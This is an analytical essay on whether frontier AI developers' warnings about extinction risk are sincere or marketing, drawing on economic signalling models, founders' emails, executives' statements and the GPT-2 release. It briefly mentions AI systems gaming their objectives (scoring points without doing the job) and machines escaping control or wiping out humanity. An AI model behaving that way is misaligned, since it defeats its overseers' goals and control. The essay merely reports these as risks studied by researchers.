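# Credibility and incentives of AI developers' public statements about risk

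## Why companies warn about their own products, and how a warning can be tested

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell businesses and the public a technology that some of their own executives say could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, said in 2023, "We face existential risk" (quoted in a sceptical Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*). Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has repeatedly given a 25% chance that AI dooms humanity or that things "go really, really badly", according to the economist Noah Smith (2026) in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*. Both companies are eyeing trillion-dollar stock-market listings (Serazio, 2026,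 *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*).

Manufacturers do not usually say that their products may be lethal, and there are two quick explanations for why AI developers do. In Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz complains that only two opinions are now heard: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that talk of such a danger is just marketing. Each opinion combines several separate questions.

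### Belief, truth and self-interest

A public warning is a statement to outsiders that a company's technology could cause a particular harm. One can ask whether the speaker believes it, whether it is true, and whether self-interest shaped when and how the speaker said it. Two polemics from opposite camps show that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers who speak of extinction, but he thinks they are wrong about the machines and still calls the result a sales pitch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take nearly the reverse position in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the danger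 is real and the executives deserve a good deal of cynicism.

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. A roofer who reports a leak profits if the owner believes him, but the roof may still leak. His motive makes his word weaker evidence, so the owner has to check the roof. For AI, checking means studying how the systems behave, working through the arguments about more capable ones, and asking people who have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that researchers with no corporate incentive, themselves included, warned against racing to build smarter-than-human AI years before today's companies existed. Smith cites a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers, about a third of whom put the probability of human extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Kantrowitz calls the percentages that AI company employees offer guesswork, and his objection applies to the survey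 too. The survey shows how far the worry extends beyond chief executives, but it does not measure the risk.

Self-interest can shape a warning that its author sincerely believes. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, he left that threat out and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He may have done so out of self-interest, or because he was keeping to what he thought the committee wanted to discuss. We can infer very little from the change about whether he had stopped believing what he wrote in 2015.

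### Who is listening

The simplest reason to warn of a catastrophe is that the speaker thinks it is possible and wants governments and the public to do something about it. A second reason is recruitment, since researchers who worry about AI will more readily join a company that seems to share their worry. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that companies may warn in order to look like the "good guys" to such researchers and to lawmakers.

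The computer scientist Andrew Ng lists several less flattering incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. One is to persuade investors that a technology capable of destroying the world must be worth a lot. Another is to influence lawmakers. Ng alleges that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release their models openly. That would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves, and lobbying records are the place to check for it. A third incentive is that fear easily attracts attention from the press and the public. Ng has also watched people begin with mild statements, receive praise and grow more alarmist, then keep going because they wanted to stay consistent. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

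Companies also write warnings with courts and shareholders in mind. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus with the US securities regulator. In the passages called risk factors, it tells investors what could damage the business. Describing a danger there makes the company harder to sue for hiding it.

The same audiences also give companies reasons to keep quiet. Customers may avoid a product whose maker calls it dangerous. A written acknowledgement of a risk can protect a company against claims by its shareholders, but it also helps an injured user's lawyer prove that the company knew. Legislators and voters may want far more than the speaker intended. Kantrowitz describes politicians using the warnings of Anthropic researchers in 2026 to call for hearings and pauses. Rivals gain when a company slows down or admits a weakness that their salespeople can quote.

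Because these incentives differ by audience, a company that tailored its message would sound alarming to investors and lawmakers and reassuring to customers. A useful check is therefore to compare what the company told each group at about the same time, without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

### The argument that fear sells AI

Most sceptics concentrate on investors and the press. Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that because AI is extremely expensive and its business model remains speculative, the companies need people to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful, and claiming that it could end civilisation makes it sound so. Mint's *AI doomsaying* adds that investors have not yet seen enough cases of immediate business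 returns, and that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. Psychology also gives the sceptics some support. The Straits Times column cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers who admitted the weaknesses of their case became more persuasive, especially with educated or sceptical listeners. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman himself has made the same charge against a competitor, over a model that Anthropic was presenting as unusually dangerous.

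Smith finds the theory hard to reconcile with how people buy things. He imagines a door-to-door salesman telling customers that his microwave oven will also paralyse the whole family for life and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Nobody would listen to the rest of the pitch. Smith thinks that most people at the two companies are sincere, and that they build the technology anyway because they expect someone less scrupulous to build it if they stop. Seymour sees that same reasoning as the sales pitch, because it uses the risk to justify the product. Kantrowitz argues that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they invite pauses and slowdowns just when the companies need fast growth to support their valuations and share sales.

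Smith's objection works against the claim that fear wins customers, but it is much weaker against the claim that fear wins investors. A shareholder may pay for a small chance of owning part of a world-changing technology that he would not want to use himself. Kantrowitz's objection does apply to the claim about investors, because a halt to data-centre construction would cut the revenue they are paying for.

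If warnings reliably raised valuations, one would expect every developer to issue them, mostly around funding rounds. For years Meta issued no such warnings, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly ridiculed fears of extinction. In 2024, a year in which Anthropic was raising money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very optimistic essay about medicine and longer lives. Two cases cannot refute a tendency, and optimism is also a way to pitch investors, but these cases count against the idea that fear is the industry's standard way of raising funds.

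A weaker claim remains. Serazio says that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising. This claim is about the warnings' effects, so proof that an executive is sincere would not refute it. For the same reason, it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Establishing the claim would require evidence of what investors did after they heard the warnings.

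### What makes a statement informative

Economists have studied how a listener should treat statements from someone with a stake in the outcome. The hardest case for the listener is cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that listeners cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the receiver can learn.

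The textbook version of the model shows why. Suppose the true danger θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants to take precautions equal to θ, while the company wants a slightly stronger reaction, θ + 0.1. If the public took an exact number at face value, the company would inflate it, and the public knows this. Two vague messages can still work: "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A company that observes a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either, so it gains nothing by switching its message. In general, for a bias b, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the "low" interval disappears and the company's messages convey no information. With a bias of 0.1 they convey some, but "high" covers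 everything from a moderate danger to the worst possible one.

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim it supports. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines how employers can learn which applicants are productive. In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. A quantity y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't get the education if 1 > 2 − y*, so the threshold must exceed 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so the threshold must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, even though education does not raise productivity in the example. This depends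 on what Spence calls his critical assumption, that the signal costs one group more than the other. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

A company that postpones a profitable release may well lose the same revenue whether or not its executives believe the product is dangerous. Executives who believe in the danger expect the delay to avert some harm, while non-believers expect no benefit. The expense alone therefore does not show that executives believe in the danger. If a delay also brings free publicity, or if the company could not have served the customers anyway, non-believers would delay just as readily. A delay can be informative even if the company does not intend it as a message, just as employers in Spence's model can learn from applicants' schooling even if the applicants do not think of it as a signal.

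Verifiable disclosure means releasing a statement with evidence that outsiders can check. Models of it assume that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, as Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, buyers know that the seller has counted them, and any label must be true. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects this does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman facing a customer or a regulated firm facing its regulator,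 and describes the listener's best policy as "extreme skepticism".

A firm's silence should count against it under certain conditions. Milgrom requires that the listener can detect that the firm is withholding something. Grossman requires claims precise enough to verify, which excludes his example of a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our next model may be dangerous" is also too vague to verify. A firm can meet Grossman's condition by publishing a test with its method and results.

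Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information that would move their company's share price. Part of the answer, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) restates it, is that a firm may have no evidence and be unable to prove that it has none. Suppose that half of Grossman's sellers never counted their apples, and that every number up to 100 is equally likely. An unlabelled box might then come from a seller who never counted, in which case it holds 50 apples on average, or from one who is hiding a low count. Buyers who allow for both possibilities will pay for about 41 apples, so sellers who have counted fewer than 41 leave their boxes unlabelled and pass for sellers who never counted.

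If outsiders do not know whether an AI developer has tested for a danger, they cannot distinguish a company that ran the test and withheld a result it disliked from one that never ran it. A company that foresees this has a reason not to run the test. Compulsory tests and outside evaluators are valuable partly because they let the public know that there is a result to ask for.

Companies can also be strategic about when they disclose a risk or incident. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models a sender who chooses when to reveal evidence about a changing situation. When the evidence is dated, the sender releases bad news only once it is too old to lower the listener's opinion of the present situation. A company that announces a failure together with its repair fits this pattern, but so does one that needed a month to understand what had happened. The disclosure lag, which is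 the time between a company learning of a risk or incident and telling the public, therefore cannot show the company's motive without records of what it knew in the meantime.

### A worked example

Delaying a profitable release can be stronger evidence than a public warning that an executive believes the danger is serious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 executives hold this belief. Of the believers, 80% warn the public, and 60% of non-believers do the same because they see that fear helps sell the product. Believers then make up 80 of the 140 executives who warn, so a warning should raise the probability that an executive is a believer from 50% to about 57%. Now suppose that 40% of believers and 5% of non-believers delay a profitable release. Believers make up 40 of the 45 who delay, so a delay should raise the probability from 50% to about 89%.

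| What the executive does | Believers | Non-believers | Probability of belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Gives no warning | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Delays a profitable release | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Releases on schedule | 60% | 95% | 39% |

How far each action moves the probability depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. If delays brought so much publicity that 30% of non-believers also chose them, a delay would raise the probability to only 57%, the same as a warning does. The result also depends on the starting point. A listener who begins at 20% ends at 25% after a warning and at 67% after a delay. On these figures, an on-schedule release is only modest evidence of disbelief, because most believers also release on schedule. These are all probabilities that the executive believes in the danger, not that the danger is real, since an executive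 can give up a great deal of money for a mistaken belief.

### Dating what a company knew

Judging whether a warning came late requires a recognition date, which is the date of the earliest evidence that people inside the company took that particular risk seriously. Some kinds of evidence establish this date better than others.

Internal documents from the time are the best evidence for testing a warning, because the people who wrote them did not know how events would turn out and were usually writing for colleagues who had to act on what they read. But outsiders mostly see these documents through lawsuits and leaks, as happened with the tobacco companies, and whoever releases them chooses which ones. A message from one worried engineer is also weaker evidence than a paper that senior managers acted on.

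Sworn testimony ranks next. A witness risks prosecution for lying and often has to answer hostile questions. But he speaks years after the events, lawyers have prepared him, and he can say that he does not remember.

Dated public texts, such as blog posts, papers and interviews, are easy to verify, and nobody can backdate them. They rank lower because the author was addressing an audience and had all the incentives described above. But they are excellent evidence that a person had thought of a risk by a certain date. Altman's 2015 text shows that he had considered extinction by machine by that year, whatever his reasons for publishing it.

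Later recollections are the least reliable evidence. Memory drifts towards what people have since learned, and a founder recounting his company's history has an interest in appearing far-sighted or, if a lawsuit is pending, unaware of the risk.

This method gives the latest possible date of recognition. Newly released documents can only move that date earlier, so a disclosure lag calculated from the surviving record is a minimum.

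## When developers first wrote about the danger, and whether the industry hid it

On 13 September 2026 Dario Amodei told the CBS programme *Sunday Morning* that his own industry had lied to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "For too long the industry lied". According to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), he meant that companies had presented AI as positively as they could and concealed that it carried risks. He added that Anthropic had never done so but that too much of the industry had. ABC Color also reports that he exempted Anthropic, and neither Infobae nor ABC Color reports him naming a company that had lied.

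Amodei had a stake in the accusation, because customers and lawmakers who believe that the other developers lied have a reason to prefer Anthropic, which says it did not. The company has "centered its brand around AI safety and transparency", according to CBS News' *Anthropic*, and Amodei had published an essay the day before asking the industry to slow down.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. An executive who denies a danger because he thinks it is imaginary is not lying, even if he turns out to be wrong. Other executives have played the danger down, admitting that it exists but giving it less weight in public than in private, and others have said nothing. Showing that a denial was a lie requires evidence of what the speaker believed at the time, and outsiders have very little of it for most companies.

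### Warnings that came before the products

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In 2011, a year after DeepMind began, he gave an interview in which he talked "very candidly" about the risks of AI, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He ranked AI first among the dangers of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. His audience was small. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces the letter of invitation, in which the sender denies being a journalist and asks experts for an informal interview for LessWrong, a community blog. DeepMind had nothing to sell to the public in 2011. It needed investors and researchers, and a few of the blog's readers might have been either, but Legg was speaking to people who already worried about AI.

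The argument reached a much larger audience in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a best-selling book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Also in 2014, Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began to warn about the danger. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". He had no AI laboratory at the time. He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers studying such risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The gift is only slightly better evidence of his belief than the remark, because $10 million is a small sum for Musk and philanthropy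 is good publicity.

Sam Altman's two blog posts of February 2015 are the most explicit of these early warnings. OpenAI did not yet exist, and he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he explains why he thought superhuman machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Even without being evil, a machine indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

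Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) asks for regulation that would have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the law might confine development to computers cut off from the internet, or require a human to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. Altman also wanted governments to give "lots of funding" to groups that complied. He would soon lead a group that might have qualified, so a sceptic could read the post as groundwork for a business. But the post doesn't mention a planned laboratory, and Altman thought superhuman machines were probably decades away.

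At the end of the second post, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei). By February 2015, six years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei therefore knew in detail the argument that AI could cause human extinction, though reading a friend's draft does not prove that he agreed with it.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

By May 2015 Altman was planning a laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of his emails with Musk and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. On 25 May Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

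On 24 June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also planned to release a letter calling for regulation once the laboratory was under way, with a message that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed. Altman had already called for regulation on his blog, so he was not concealing his views. But he timed his next appeal to follow the launch of his own organisation, when it would present him as a responsible builder and might also persuade more people.

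That same month, Altman also said publicly that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, which surveys what technology executives have said about extinction.

The founders wrote OpenAI's launch announcement mainly to attract staff. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote to Altman on 8 December. Brockman wanted messaging that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk also wanted the public to "root for us", and he wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. In the opening paragraphs they exchanged on 8 December, Musk and Altman promised to benefit humanity, to work free of financial obligations and to keep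 AI out of the hands of the few. The paragraphs don't mention danger, although three weeks earlier Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015 had the same emphasis, though further down it included one sentence acknowledging that human-level AI could do society enormous damage if people built or used it wrongly. In an interview about the launch, which Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes, Altman said that AI should be "freely available to everyone" and not belong to a single entity far more powerful than any human. Readers could learn from these statements that the founders saw some danger, but not that Altman had ranked it above every other threat to humanity ten months earlier. Since his earlier posts were public, OpenAI was playing down the danger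 rather than concealing it.

In its years as a non-profit, OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion it had been promised. Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, as Fortune (2024) reports from a company blog post. Although the $1 billion was only a commitment, and Musk had promised to cover whatever others did not provide, the founders chose the number for its effect on their audience.

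The widest gap between what the founders said publicly and privately concerned openness. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked the plan to spread AI as widely as possible, comparing it to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. When a correspondent sent the article to Musk in January 2016, Sutskever replied to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the company's name meant everyone should benefit from AI, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

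Applicants who joined because OpenAI promised openness would have wanted to know that. But the founders did not keep the whole plan secret. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired magazine, saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but he left out the part of the plan about recruitment.

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of the organization. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their decisions and made them careless about control. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.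 They could not tell after almost two years of working with him, which is a reason for outsiders not to infer his motives from his public statements.

An email that Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018 is harder to classify, because sceptics and defenders of the company can both quote it accurately. Brockman wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," and listed ways to keep it, including staying a non-profit if possible and putting more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" at other institutions. He also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and reported that wealthy people had a "very large appetite" for investing. He seems to have feared extinction and to have understood that a reputation for fearing it was valuable.

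### Public texts from 2016 to 2022

In these years, developers wrote more mildly in their publications than OpenAI's founders did to one another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Amodei, then at Google, is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, or a system finding a way to score points without doing its job. *Concrete Problems* argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking superintelligence. Its readers were machine-learning researchers, many of whom regarded talk of extinction as science fiction. The paper was not promoting a product, and its restraint probably won the subject more readers than a warning about extinction would have.

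OpenAI's Charter followed in April 2018. The draft that Altman sent to Musk a week before its planned release expresses concern about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. It also says that OpenAI will publish less because of safety and security concerns, which turned Sutskever's private view of 2016 into policy. OpenAI addressed the Charter to the public and to other laboratories, but it was about to need investors as well. Three weeks after Altman shared the draft, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who reported to Musk, told Musk that a first funding round was four to six weeks away. She also wrote that a bot's rapid improvement at the video game Dota was making people inside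 OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing required no sacrifice in 2018, though it appears to commit the company to a large one. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI to trigger the promise. Until such a rival appeared, a company that never intended to keep the promise could make it just as easily.

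In March 2019, a month after holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2, OpenAI announced a subsidiary whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk says that AGI could cause "rapid change" through machines with badly specified goals, malicious people or an economy out of control. It also says that the company would need many billions of dollars and expected, if it succeeded, to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. This is the earliest text in the series to both warn of a danger and announce an investment round. Its warning is far weaker than Brockman's "if everyone dies", so if OpenAI was using fear to impress investors, it used much less than it could have.

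Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and launched Anthropic in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. They called it an AI safety and research company and described large AI systems as unpredictable, unreliable and opaque. Anthropic sold no product until 2023, but it had shares to sell and researchers to recruit, and safety set it apart from OpenAI. Its first announcement did not mention extinction. By the summer of 2023, according to Obsolete, the New York Times was calling it the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism".

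### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had "stole[n] a charity" by turning a non-profit into a business. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that the evidence at the three-week trial in Oakland included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, along with Brockman's personal diaries. They also mention texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed trying to buy OpenAI together.

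On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over his claims about the charity and two over those about unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury therefore did not decide whether the founders had betrayed OpenAI's mission. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

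Nobody asked the jury whether OpenAI was honest about risk, so the verdict doesn't answer that question. The correspondence is still valuable evidence of what the founders believed about extinction, because neither side was trying to prove that. Musk's lawyers chose emails to show a broken promise, and OpenAI chose emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. The remarks about extinction are therefore mostly incidental, which makes them more credible. But the emails were selected for that dispute and many passages are blacked out, so a topic's absence from them doesn't show that the founders never discussed it.

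### Executives who saw nothing to fear

The larger technology companies mostly played down the danger, which Obsolete also counts as evidence against the theory that fear sells AI. When it surveyed their leaders in late 2024, Musk was the only current head who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

Zuckerberg has been the most consistent in dismissing the danger. In 2016 he said that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. According to a New York Times researcher's message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he complained that some people "fearmonger" about a danger that seemed far-fetched to him. The journalist Cade Metz, whose book *Genius Makers* is cited in *Obsolete*, writes that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook (now Meta) would do harm by pushing into AI.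 That gives Zuckerberg a motive for denial and shows that he tried to quieten someone else, but not that he privately shared Musk's fear. By April 2024 he had narrowed his claim, saying only that nothing the field was working on for the next year came close to posing an existential risk.

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and it would lose sales if governments limited how many chips developers could buy. Its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said that he had never once worried about it, although he also insisted that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei was furious at a view attributed to Huang, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control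 the whole industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", a year before he used the word "lie" about his own industry.

Others were less consistent or less forthcoming. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and his successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about the benefits of AI without mentioning extinction. Apple's Tim Cook, asked on television in 2023 about extinction, called for regulation but did not answer the question. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, agreed in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, but said four months later that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had by then signed the May 2023 statement on extinction.

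Google is the most awkward case because it had owned DeepMind, where Legg worked, since 2014. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on CBS in April 2023 that humanity could at some point lose control of the technology it was developing. The programme's narrator explained this as being about disinformation and fake images. Obsolete also cites several independent accounts of private conversations in which Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" and described superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. If those accounts are right, Page took the possibility of extinction seriously but was not very troubled by it. The accounts are second-hand, and although they would explain his public silence, they would not show that he lied in any public statement.

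### What the early dates prove

Legg in 2011, Musk in 2014 and Altman in February 2015 all took the danger seriously before they had an AI product to sell, and Musk and Altman did so before they had an AI company. This rules out the simplest version of the theory that ChatGPT's makers made up the danger to advertise it. Obsolete quotes an unnamed employee of one of the leading laboratories who said, after private conversations with "basically everyone relevant", that the founders' worry was usually genuine. This testimony is anonymous and comes from an insider, but it is consistent with the dates.

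The early dates are weaker evidence about later statements. Someone who has believed for ten years that AI might kill everyone can still choose when to mention it. OpenAI's founders knew in 2018 that their reputation for caring about safety was an asset, and they could have used it without pretending to believe anything. An early statement is also evidence only of its writer's views, so we can't infer Pichai's views from what Legg believed in 2011.

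Altman's public emphasis on the danger has changed over time. After the warnings of 2015 and his talk of existential risk in 2023, he said in a November 2023 interview that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct" and that the world was heading for its best period ever. In a September 2024 essay, he named disruption to jobs as the only downside. OpenAI was by then a large company with investors and regulators to satisfy, and Obsolete suggests that fear of regulation in particular may explain the change. It also allows that he may have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop. Private messages from 2023 and 2024 might settle why his statements changed, as those from 2015 settled what the founders thought then. By September 2026 he had moved back far enough to support Amodei's call for a slower pace.

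### Whether the industry lied

Amodei's charge is too strong when applied to the whole industry. Meta and Nvidia denied the danger, and their chief executives had obvious commercial reasons to do so, but nobody has produced evidence that either man believed otherwise. Amazon denied it under Bezos and was silent under Jassy, and Apple was also silent. Microsoft and Google played the danger down. Microsoft's Nadella conceded that it was real and then dismissed it, while Google's chief executive said very little in public about a risk that a founder of the company's own laboratory had ranked first. It is hard to accuse xAI of concealment, because Musk, its owner, has been warning loudly about the danger since 2014.

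OpenAI warned the public about the danger early, then played it down when that was convenient, first at its launch in 2015 and perhaps again in 2023 and 2024. Its founders' emails come closest to showing deception on the subject of openness, which they promoted to recruits while privately expecting to abandon it. Their public and private statements differ in strength but agree that AI is dangerous, which is the point Amodei accused the industry of lying about.

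Anthropic's claim that it never lied has held up so far, partly because outsiders have less to check it against. OpenAI's early emails are public because its founders fell out and went to court, while Anthropic's remain private. Anthropic's published texts do not deny the danger, although the first ones were mild. Amodei wrote the optimistic *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

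Amodei also made a wider claim, that Anthropic had never presented the technology as positively as possible. A former employee's account complicates that claim. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the week of the CBS interview. ABC Color quotes him as writing that AI developers sincerely believe the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this is no publicity stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press to seem sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Coxon gave no names and did not exempt Anthropic. If he is right, the most common fault in the industry's public statements has been understating the danger, and Anthropic's executives may have done so too.

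## Two models held back as dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Coxon complains that AI executives tone down their fears, but many critics think developers exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Their usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and did not release in full until November. Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times that OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release but eventually distributed it anyway, and that nothing happened except that people became more curious about the company's work. She suspects Anthropic of similar marketing with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026.

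Critics who see withholding a model as marketing argue that a developer that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and that people want what they cannot have. Both effects can occur even when the danger is real, so critics who think the danger is imaginary need other evidence, and they cite the harmless release of GPT-2.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it was not releasing that version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing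 as possible misuses. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper.

The words "too dangerous" do not appear in the post. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish. Journalists supplied the stronger wording. The Verge's headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) attributes the phrase to OpenAI, and Olson repeats it seven years later. Critics who treat GPT-2 as a failed prediction of catastrophe are judging OpenAI by a claim it did not make in its announcement.

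The post did promote OpenAI, however. It described GPT-2's writing as being of "unprecedented quality", reported record scores on a range of language tests and invited readers to apply for jobs. It also admitted that OpenAI had picked the samples by hand, that the model produced reasonable ones about half the time on familiar topics, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. Its authors included Amodei and Jack Clark, another future co-founder of Anthropic.

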